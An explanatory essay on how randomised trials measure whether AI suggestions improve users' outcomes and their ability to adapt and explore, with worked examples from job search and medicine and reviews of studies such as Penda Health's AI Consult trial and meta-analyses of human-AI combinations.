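# Measuring whether AI suggestions improve users' outcomes and leave them able to adapt and explore

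## What a live trial of AI suggestions can show

An AI suggestion is a choice, answer or next step that an AI system proposes and the user may accept, change or ignore. Such suggestions help radiologists read scans, programmers write code and unemployed people find vacancies. A live trial is an experiment in which real users do their own tasks and are randomly assigned to see the suggestions or not. The method comes from medicine, where it is called a randomised controlled trial. People who evaluate advanced AI systems also use the term "human uplift studies". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this term a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* because some of these studies find that people do no better with the AI.

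In an invented example, a public employment service runs a website where unemployed people search for work. It builds an assistant that uses each person's profile and past searches to pick ten vacancies to show at the top of the page. Before making the assistant permanent, the service wants to know whether more users find a job within twelve weeks. It also wants to know whether users can still search well when the assistant is off, when its suggestions are wrong, or when the job market shifts, and whether they still look beyond its suggestions.

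A good result on one of these points does not guarantee a good result on the others. People might find work sooner but, if they are unemployed again two years later and using a different website, have little idea how to begin. They might also find work sooner because the assistant cut short an aimless search, in which case exploring less helped them.

### Outcomes and proxy measures

The outcome is what happens to the user, or to the person the user serves. For the job seeker, it is having a job by week twelve. In medicine, the user and the beneficiary are usually different people. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) gives the example of an alert shown to a physician, where the outcome is whether the patient does better. The alert can help the patient only through what the physician does with it, so a trial may find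 no effect even when the advice is sound, because the tool delivers it badly.

A proxy measure is something easier to record that stands in for the outcome, such as clicks, applications, the share of suggestions that users accept, or a careers adviser's rating of the ten vacancies. The employment service has its click counts the same afternoon but its job counts only after three months, so it is tempting to rely on clicks. Clicks are a poor guide to the size of the benefit. *How can AI improve search and matching?* describes a trial on Sweden's largest online job board in which job seekers who saw personalised recommendations clicked and applied more often, and had 0.6% higher employment within six months. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports that steering about 800,000 job seekers in France towards firms likely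 to recruit increased job finding by 1%, for short-term contracts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for people who run such trials, uses the phrase "a credible answer to the wrong question" for a sound estimate on a badly chosen measure.

### Why users and non-users make a misleading comparison

People who choose to use the assistant differ from those who do not. If the service skipped the experiment, opened the assistant to everyone, and compared the two groups, it could mistake those differences for the assistant's effect. What Works Growth, a British centre that summarises evaluations of economic policy, begins its explanation of why job-search advice is hard to evaluate with the fact that people choose whether to seek it.

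Comparing users with non-users can greatly overstate the assistant's effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 6,000 job seekers, half are keen and half are discouraged. Without the assistant, 50% of the keen and 28% of the discouraged would find work within twelve weeks. Suppose the assistant raises everyone's chances by 3 percentage points, and that 2,100 of the keen but only 900 of the discouraged choose to use it. Then 1,392 of the 3,000 users find work (46.4%), compared with 1,038 of the 3,000 non-users (34.6%). The assistant accounts for only 3 points of this 11.8-point gap, and the rest arises because keen job seekers were more likely to use it.

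Selection can also make a tool look harmful. If people turned to the assistant mainly after months of rejections, its users would do worse than non-users even if it helped all of them. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) cite a four-week experiment on chatbot use that has this problem. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. The experimenters did not randomise the amount of use, so heavier use may have caused the worse outcomes or resulted from them.

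Statisticians can adjust for differences that the service records, such as age, schooling or time out of work, but it rarely records how keen people are.

### What random assignment repairs

In a live trial, a lottery replaces the choice. The service picks 3,000 of the 6,000 job seekers at random and shows them the suggestions. The other 3,000, the control group, use the same website without them. Each group now has about 1,500 keen and 1,500 discouraged people, and the lottery also balances, on average, every trait the service did not record. Both groups face the same economy and season. If the service runs the trial properly, any difference in job finding beyond what chance would produce is therefore due to the suggestions.

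A trial can show whether suggestions improve outcomes only if the control group receives none. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two large field experiments in France that randomly assigned job seekers to different recommendation algorithms, but every participant received recommendations. This design can show which algorithm leads to more applications or hires, but not whether any of them is better than no suggestions.

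Continue with the invented numbers. At week twelve, 1,260 people in the group with suggestions have found work (42%) and 1,170 in the control group (39%). The average effect is the difference between those shares, 3 percentage points, or 30 extra people in work per thousand. Another draw of the lottery would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures vary:

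$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{3000} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{3000}} \approx 0.0127$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points. If the service repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true average effect. In practice, the service should take seriously any benefit from 5 to 55 extra jobs per thousand people. That is a wide range for somebody deciding whether to pay for the assistant, and 3 points is an optimistic effect to assume. If the French increase of 1% is proportional, it would raise a rate of 39% by only 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size.

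The interval describes uncertainty about the average, not how much individual users differ. An average of 3 points could mean that the assistant helped three people in a hundred find work and harmed nobody, or that it helped eight find work and kept five from jobs they would otherwise have found. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, and that searching through subgroups produces unreliable findings unless the analysis is well designed. A positive average also doesn't show that every suggestion was sound, a point that *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes about AI-assisted diagnosis.

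The 3 points are also the effect of being offered suggestions, because people who ignored the ten vacancies still count in the group that received them. Moving these people to the control group would bring back self-selection.

Assigning the assistant by lottery doesn't solve every problem. People in the control group may ask a general-purpose chatbot for job vacancies, in which case the trial compares the assistant with whatever else people use. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group can seldom get the drug. Participants can also tell whether they have the assistant, so part of the effect may come from their expectations. That may not matter much for a service that will launch the assistant openly, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to attribute the effect to the algorithm.

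*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template for reporting a finding without overgeneralizing. For the invented trial, the report would read roughly as follows: "Among unemployed users of this website, assignment to the assistant raised the share who found work within twelve weeks by an estimated 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.5), compared with the same website without suggestions. Claims about other job seekers, or about a later version of the assistant, need more evidence."

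### How other kinds of study differ

A benchmark test needs no users. The service could feed the assistant old profiles and count how often its ten vacancies include the job the person took. This measures how well the algorithm predicts and is easy to repeat for every new version, but it does not show what people will do with the predictions, and an accurate predictor may not help its user at all. Paskov and colleagues say that benchmarks alone predict real-world effects poorly, particularly on economically important tasks.

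In a laboratory task, the researcher writes the problem. Volunteers might spend an hour choosing vacancies for a fictional welder, half of them with AI suggestions. If chance decides who gets the suggestions, the study can establish cause and effect as firmly as a live trial can, and the researcher, who knows the right answers, can plant errors among them. But the study leaves open whether people would behave the same way over twelve weeks when their own rent depends on the choice. Most of the experimental evidence on algorithmic advice comes from studies like this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 and classed 206 as laboratory or vignette studies (a vignette is a short written case) and 68 as real-world studies. These proportions are probably about right, although this was a rapid review in which an AI tool did the searching and screening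 and one person checked the results, and 21 of the 274 turned out to have no random assignment. Realistic studies also have a weakness. Paskov and colleagues found that the longer and more lifelike a study is, the more chances its control group has to start using the AI or to pick up habits from people who use it.

A before-and-after study compares this spring's job seekers, who have the assistant, with last spring's, who did not. It can show that outcomes changed, but not whether the assistant or something else, such as a new warehouse opening nearby, caused the change. If the service follows the same people over time, they also get better at searching just through practice. If it picks people for the assistant because they have just had a terrible month, many will do better the next month anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

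Satisfaction surveys show how users feel about a tool, which matters when its use is voluntary, but they are weak evidence that the tool works. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical-reasoning problems, but they overestimated how well they had done. A job seeker who likes the assistant may likewise misjudge whether it shortened the search.

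### Adaptation, exploration and the capacity to explore

The trial described so far compares job finding while the assistant is on. The service's other two concerns need measurements of their own.

Unassisted performance is how well a user does the task with the suggestions switched off. Adaptation also includes doing well when the suggestions are wrong or the task itself changes. A person can manage one of these and fail another. For example, a job seeker may search competently without suggestions but, when shown ten suggested vacancies, apply for a driving job that requires a licence they do not hold. Another may spot that bad suggestion but keep looking for work in a trade that local employers no longer hire for.

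Much of the evidence on adaptation comes from controlled experiments on set tasks, not from live use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports several randomised experiments and describes the earlier evidence as largely correlational, based on surveys and interviews. A survey that links heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking does not show that anyone lost a skill, because people who find such thinking hard may use AI more. There is little evidence from the field. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) counts one contested observational study, aviation's older experience with autopilots, and some small or correlational findings. In the observational study, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics had introduced AI assistance.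 The study has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison. All the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review had people use an algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with use or carried over to later decisions.

Exploration is the behaviour of examining or trying options other than the familiar or suggested one to find out whether they are better. The website's logs record much of this behaviour, including which vacancies a person opened, in which occupations, and how far from home. But the logs can understate or overstate the capacity to explore, which is what a person could do if they had to. For example, one user might open only the ten suggested vacancies because they are good, but be able to name and contact a dozen other employers. In the logs, that user would look like a worse explorer than someone who browses twenty occupations because the assistant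 lays them out, but has no idea how to look up another without it.

Adaptation is different from both exploring and being able to explore. After a plant closure, a worker can adapt by making one call to a former colleague, without exploring at all. Someone who explores a great deal can still fail to notice that half the suggestions are out of date.

More exploration is not always better. Digital job-search tools commonly push people to consider a wider range of occupations, but *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a randomised experiment with the French public employment service, identifies a large group of pessimistic job seekers whose main difficulties were low effort and low aspirations rather than too narrow a search. For them, viewing more occupations would be a poor sign of progress. A fall in the number of occupations viewed by the assistant's users would also be ambiguous,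 and the acceptance rate would not resolve the ambiguity. Li and colleagues suggest finding out whether users understood what a recommendation was for, weighed real alternatives, and could have turned it down.

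## Why an accurate predictor may not help its user

A suggestion can improve an outcome only if somebody does something differently because of it. Suppose, for now, that suggestions affect the outcome only through the user's decision. Users who would have made the same decision anyway then get the same outcome with or without the tool, so the whole benefit comes from the decisions that change:

$$\text{average benefit} = \text{share of decisions changed} \times \text{average gain on those decisions}$$

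A less accurate tool can help its users more, as two hypothetical tools illustrate. The first is right 90% of the time but changes only 2% of its users' decisions, and those changes improve outcomes by 1 point on average. Its average benefit is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 points. The second is right 70% of the time but changes 20% of decisions, and those changes improve outcomes by 5 points on average. Its average benefit is 0.20 × 5 = 1 point, fifty times as large. If a point is one percentage point in the chance of having a job by week twelve, the first tool puts 2 extra people in work per 10,000 users, and the second puts 100.

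The gain is a net figure, so it can be positive even when some changed decisions left the user worse off. Accuracy can raise the number of good changes and lower the number of bad ones, but it does not determine either number.

The identity leaves out other effects of suggestions. They might save a job seeker two hours a week without changing where she applies, or lead forty people to apply for the same vacancy, so that one user's gain is another's loss. The share of decisions changed is also hard to observe, since nobody sees what the same person would have chosen without the suggestion. The employment service could ask users to choose before they see the ten vacancies and again afterwards, though people who have just made a choice may be more reluctant to change it.

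### Suggestions that match what the user would have done

A job website's assistant shows a welder ten welding jobs at the top of the page. He had already bookmarked eight of them and would have found the other two by lunchtime. The assistant predicted his choices almost perfectly, but he would have made the same choices without it.

The benchmark test on old profiles rewards this, because every job it counts as correct is one that somebody found without the assistant. An assistant could therefore get a perfect score and save its users time without helping them in any other way. The test also counts it as a mistake to suggest a vacancy that the person overlooked but would have got if they had applied.

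### Predictions with no clear remedy

A prediction may give users new information without helping them decide what to do. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college official who wants first-year students to return for a second year. Some students are at risk because paid work takes up their time, and others because they have not grasped calculus. Midterm grades are a good predictor of who will leave because both problems lower them, but the official cannot tell from the grades whether to offer money or tutoring. A question about the student's job or a diagnostic calculus test predicts who will leave less accurately but is more useful for making that choice.

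Their simplest mathematical model shows this exactly, as in the following example. Each student has a one-in-four chance of lacking money and, independently, a one-in-four chance of lacking calculus, and returns only if they lack neither. Of every 16 students, on average 9 return, 3 lack only money, 3 lack only calculus and 1 lacks both. The official can fix one problem per student, at a cost equal to half the value of keeping a student.

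| What the official knows about each student | Correct predictions, out of 16 | Result of giving aid to the students identified | Net value, in students kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they will leave | 16 | 7 receive aid, 3 stay because of it | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 |
| Whether they lack money | 13 | 4 receive aid, 3 stay because of it | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Whether they lack only money | 12 | 3 receive aid, 3 stay because of it | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |

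An official who knows for certain who will leave does best to do nothing, because more than half the aid would go to students whom aid alone cannot keep. The ranking by usefulness is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. If each remedy cost only a fifth of the value of keeping a student, knowing who will leave would be worth as much as keeping 1.6 students, but knowing who lacks money would still be worth more, at 2.8. The official would then give aid to the students who lack money and tutor everyone else.

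Liu and colleagues prove a general version for yes-or-no circumstances and outcomes. Some other single measurement is more useful than predicting the outcome unless one action always secures a good result, whatever the person's circumstances. The theorem has limited practical force because it compares outcome prediction with every conceivable measurement, including ones that nobody can take, and assumes that the official knows how each circumstance affects the outcome. A college that already holds the midterm grades may have no easy way to find out which students lack only money. But more useful measurements do exist, such as the paper's example of the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which, unlike a cough, indicates which treatment to use.

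Like the college official, an employment adviser who reads that a client has an 80% chance of still being out of work in a year can't tell from that score what help the client needs. The client may need childcare, a forklift licence or a better CV, and the score is the same in each case.

### Predictions that assume past practice

Even when the possible actions are clear, the model may not predict the outcome of each one. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual outcome model in cancer care estimates the chance of an outcome assuming doctors keep treating patients as they always have. A doctor choosing a treatment needs a prediction under intervention, an estimate of what would happen to this patient under each available action.

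An accurate prediction can lead its user to a worse decision. Suppose that doctors have given chemotherapy to nearly every woman with a large breast tumour, and that it worked. The records then show few recurrences among these women, and a model built from the records correctly gives them a low risk. A doctor who skips chemotherapy because the risk is low withholds the treatment that made it low. The doctor needed to know the untreated risk, which is the chance of recurrence with no further treatment.

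Something similar can happen on the employment service's website. If advisers have sent only experienced carers to care homes, its records might show that people who apply there find work fast. An assistant that learned this pattern would suggest care homes to former bricklayers.

To estimate outcomes under each action from ordinary records, an analyst needs data on every factor that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Advisers rarely record all of these factors, and neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm makes up for the missing ones. A trial that assigns actions at random avoids this problem, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that single trials are usually too small to tailor predictions to many patient characteristics.

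### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

Monitoring a model's accuracy after launch can fail completely to reveal that the model is harmful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It decides to keep treating the patients with the best chance of surviving six months. A model that uses tumour growth rate correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited and kept it for those who did not.

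In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without. A common measure of a predictor is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the AUC here is 0.60. If the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model now separates the groups better because the patients it ranked low have done even worse. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found such harmful cases without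 assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

A rising AUC is not always a bad sign, though. Its meaning depends on who received treatment before and whom the model now selects:

| Whom the hospital treats once it uses the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
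| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The most familiar case is probably that of high-risk patients who previously had no treatment. Suppose a model identifies people with a high risk of a heart attack, their doctors prescribe a drug, and the drug prevents many of the heart attacks. The high-risk group's heart attack rate is now closer to everyone else's, so the model's AUC falls. A monitoring team that treats a lower AUC as a fault could withdraw a model that is saving lives.

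Calibration is another common test. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed the problem, since the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance and only 20% survived. But the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model on recent data. The updated model would give these patients a 20% chance, which would be correct while the hospital withheld their treatment, and it would still rank them last.

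Good calibration both before and after launch is a warning sign of a different sort. For each group of patients, the change in the outcome rate obeys a version of the benefit identity:

$$\text{change in outcome rate} = \text{change in share treated} \times \text{effect of treatment}$$

For the patients with fast-growing tumours, the change in outcome rate is −1 × 20 = −20 percentage points. If the model is exactly right about every group both before and after launch, the change is zero in every group. One of the two terms on the right must then be zero in each group, so either the model did not change who received treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. If a hospital reports excellent calibration both before and after launch, this therefore implies that the model had no effect on the outcome it predicts.

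These proofs assume a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no patient trait, one yes-or-no outcome and an unchanging mix of patients. They also assume that the hospital treated either everyone or no one before it had the model, and that it now follows the model's threshold exactly. Most hospitals treated some patients and not others before using a model, so the table's results don't apply to them directly. With a few hundred patients, a model can also look calibrated by chance when outcome rates have changed by several percentage points.

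The calibration result also covers only the predicted outcome, which here is survival. If the hospital had instead stopped radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but it would still have been useful because those patients would have avoided the side effects. The result does mean that stable accuracy is not evidence that survival improved. To test whether it did, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes.

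### Good advice that goes to waste

People may also fail to get the right answer from a model that can produce it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and colleagues (2026). When the researchers tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on their own, the models identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These figures don't measure whether the models helped, which depends on how well people do without them.

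Some of the loss probably happens before the model gives any advice. A test case usually sets out the relevant facts, while a sick person may type "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and leave out a skipped insulin injection. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tried four scripted cases of this kind on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced that number to zero. In the vomiting case, none of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in their first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. Each case ran once per model and condition, with scripted patients, and the models corrected most of the dangerous plans that patients stated outright, so these results cannot show how often real users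 come to harm. But they suggest that newer models still depend on the user to volunteer the decisive fact, and that part of the remedy is to design the tool differently.

People can also receive the advice and not benefit from it. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in March 2024 with 600 people in Germany who had no medical training. Each participant read a description of a real patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then chose again after reading a page of advice from either ChatGPT or a symptom checker called Ada. The advice was already written, so participants did not have to get it from a chatbot themselves. The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before the advice and 54.2% after).

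ChatGPT's advice may have been little more accurate than its users' own judgment, so the trial does not show that they ignored good advice. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, puts the accuracy of language models at 57.8% to 76.0% on decisions like these, and that of laypeople at 47.3% to 62.4%. Advice from a model at the low end of that range could help laypeople only a little. Ada's answers were right in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, and its users ended up fairly close to that. The trial had no group that chose twice without advice, so part of any change could come from a second look at the case, but that cannot by itself explain why the Ada group gained and the ChatGPT group did not.

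*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how people combine AI output with their own judgement. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems predate today's chatbots. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Differences are given in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores within a group, so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

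Two tasks from the same set of experiments show that people working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone or better than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it. The pattern held across the whole collection, with the combination beating both by 0.46 standard deviations where people alone did better than the AI, and falling 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI where the AI alone did better.

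The hotel-review users improved by 14 points with AI assistance, closing most of their 18-point gap with the AI, although readers often take the negative result to mean that assistance makes people worse. The comparison with the AI alone matters to an organisation that could let the AI decide. It matters much less to the employment service, because job seekers must attend interviews themselves and the relevant alternative is a job seeker with no suggestions. The shortfall is probably also a little exaggerated, since using the better of two noisy averages as the standard tends to set it slightly too high.

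The gap remains with newer AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering only generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may well contain errors. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and the models they tested are older than those now on sale. Still, both effects are in the same direction as in the earlier analysis, which used an almost entirely separate set of studies.

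Both analyses measure performance on tasks, usually soon after the person sees the AI's output. They support the claim that suggestions can improve decisions, but they don't directly measure outcomes such as jobs found or patients cured. Results also vary so much between experiments that neither average can be used to predict the effect of a particular tool.

### Where better accuracy does help

Accuracy still matters, and for some decisions a prediction is all the user is missing. For example, someone who knows it will rain takes an umbrella, so a better forecast means fewer wet walks and fewer umbrellas carried unnecessarily.

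Some job-search decisions are like this. Many advertised vacancies are already filled, and the right response to a filled vacancy is always to skip it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 200 of 1,000 advertised vacancies are filled and that each application takes half an hour. One model flags 150 of the filled vacancies and wrongly flags 20 open ones. A better model flags 190 and wrongly flags 10. A user who planned to apply to all 1,000 but skips the flagged ones avoids 75 hours of useless applications with the first model and 95 with the second, and misses 10 fewer open vacancies with the second. Greater accuracy directly improves the result here because the user only needs to know whether each vacancy is filled.

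The theorem of Liu and colleagues supports this reply. It shows that when one action always secures the good outcome, no measurement is more useful than a prediction of the outcome. Experiments offer some support too. In both of Vaccaro's analyses, AI improved on unaided human performance by more when the AI alone did better than the people alone. The benefit seems to depend on how much better the tool is than its user, which readers can't tell from the tool's accuracy score unless the user has been scored too. This pattern comes from comparing different experiments, most of them about set tasks, and other differences between those tasks may explain part of it.

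A service can learn a good deal about which kind of case it has before it pays for a trial. It can start by writing down what a user should do in response to each possible prediction. If two people with the same score need different help, the service needs to know more than the score to choose the right help for each. If one response is right for everyone with that score, the service should check what evidence shows that the response works, and whether that evidence comes from people like those who would now receive it.

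Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2019), in *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy*, turn this into a procedure. Their example is Crohn's disease, a bowel disease that can lead to major surgery. A model predicts each patient's risk of surgery within five years. The proposed rule gives one drug type to low-risk patients and a stronger combination to high-risk patients. Before anyone runs a trial, researchers can imitate one with existing records:

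$$\text{expected surgery rate under the rule} = P(\text{low}) \times R(\text{single drug} \mid \text{low}) + P(\text{high}) \times R(\text{combination} \mid \text{high})$$

Here P is the share of patients in a risk group, and R is the surgery rate they would have on the drugs the rule assigns them. In a made-up example, 70% of patients are low-risk, and 10% of them would need surgery if given the single drug. The other 30% are high-risk, and 20% of them would need surgery if given the combination. The surgery rate under the rule would then be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. If the actual rate among all patients under ordinary care was 15%, the rule looks worth testing. Researchers should calculate this on patients whose data they did not use to build the model or choose the rule.

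Like any prediction under intervention, the calculation requires the strong assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and surgery. Where an earlier trial assigned the treatments at random, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using its data instead, by averaging the outcomes of patients whose assigned treatment matched the rule. Both methods assume that people follow the rule, and users who ignore or misread the suggestions will usually get less of the benefit.

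The employment service can also roughly estimate the largest possible benefit by asking a few hundred users where they plan to apply and comparing their plans with the assistant's suggestions. Suppose the suggestions differ from the plans of 10% of users, and advisers think that following them would raise those users' chances of finding work by at most 4 percentage points. The average benefit across all users would then be at most 0.4 percentage points, however accurate the assistant is, and the trial with 3,000 people in each group would be too small to detect it.

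## Choosing the outcome, the comparison and the size of the trial

The number of people a trial needs depends on whose outcome the employment service counts, when it counts it, what it compares the suggestions with, and which harms it records. The service should write down these choices before it enrols anybody. If it waits for the data and then tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an assistant with no effect would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of appearing to affect at least one of them.

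### Whose outcome, and when

The assistant matters to the service and to employers as well as to job seekers. The service cares about its advisers' time and its benefit payments, and employers care about how long new staff stay. Even "a job" needs a definition. In the French trial that steered job seekers towards firms likely to recruit, the gain was in short-term contracts, so a service that counted only permanent posts might have found no gain.

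The result also depends on when the trial measures employment. Suppose the assistant only helps people find the same jobs four weeks sooner. If 3% of job seekers would normally find work between weeks 12 and 16, the trial will show a gain of 3 percentage points at week 12 and almost none after a year. Four extra weeks of wages are a real benefit, but "30 extra people in work per thousand" describes it poorly. Counting the weeks each person worked during the year would be better, though the service would have to wait a year for the result.

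### Choosing the comparison

The result depends as much on what the comparison group gets as on the assistant.

| What the comparison group gets | What the trial can show |
|---|---|
| The same website without suggestions | Whether the assistant is better than no assistant |
| The website's existing list of recommended vacancies | Whether the assistant is better than the current tool |
| Half an hour with a careers adviser | Whether the assistant can replace an adviser |
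| The same time spent on an activity without advice | Whether the advice helps, or only the time and attention |

The same assistant could do well against the first of these and badly against the third. The service should usually compare the assistant with whatever its users would have without it.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, used a version of the last comparison. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine groups. Everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed a hobby or interest.

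Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. But these groups scored no better than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being from several questionnaires (a difference of −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Straight after the conversation, they had scored slightly worse (−0.09, from −0.15 to −0.03). If the researchers had measured success by whether people followed the advice, they would have concluded that the advice worked.

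People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they had not. But the same was true in the hobby group, where the gap was, if anything, larger. Self-selection may explain both gaps, since people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely to take advice and to feel better later. People also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

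The result of this trial depends on which groups are compared. In half of the advice groups, the chatbot was given the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. At follow-up, people in these groups had higher well-being than people whose chatbot gave advice without this information (by 0.05, from 0.01 to 0.08). The difference between them and the hobby group was almost exactly zero (from −0.06 to 0.06). If the trial had compared only the two kinds of advice, researchers would have concluded that personalised advice improves well-being.

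The chatbot also made suggestions in the hobby conversation, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed them. Every group had some kind of conversation with the chatbot. By the follow-up, well-being had returned to roughly its starting level, which suggests that neither kind of conversation had a lasting effect, but without an untreated group, we can't tell whether well-being would otherwise have fallen. The hobby group was also small, at about 256 people. Because the trial randomly assigned participants in equal numbers to nine groups, only one of which discussed hobbies, the standard error for the comparison of advice with hobbies is about 1.6 times what it would have been if half the participants had discussed hobbies.

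### Choosing which harms to record

An assistant might lead people to send more hopeless applications, or to accept worse jobs than they would have found by waiting. The service should list such harms in advance and record them in both groups, because some people will do badly whichever group they are in. In the personal-advice trial, about 6% to 8% of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or got markedly worse. The rate was much the same in the hobby group as in the advice groups, but it would have looked alarming in a study of the advice groups alone.

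### Better notes and patient outcomes in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Its AI Consult tool sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Red marks a possible danger, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can reject the advice.

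Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A lottery within each clinic gave about half the clinicians access to an AI tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. By their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

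These figures are for the last seven weeks of the study, when Penda was coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showing them how they ranked at resolving red alerts. In the first month, without the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which chance could explain. So the 13% is best understood as the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. The ratings were also noisy, because two physicians who read the same note agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

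A good note may result from better care or only from fuller writing, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more fully. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of the answers were missing.

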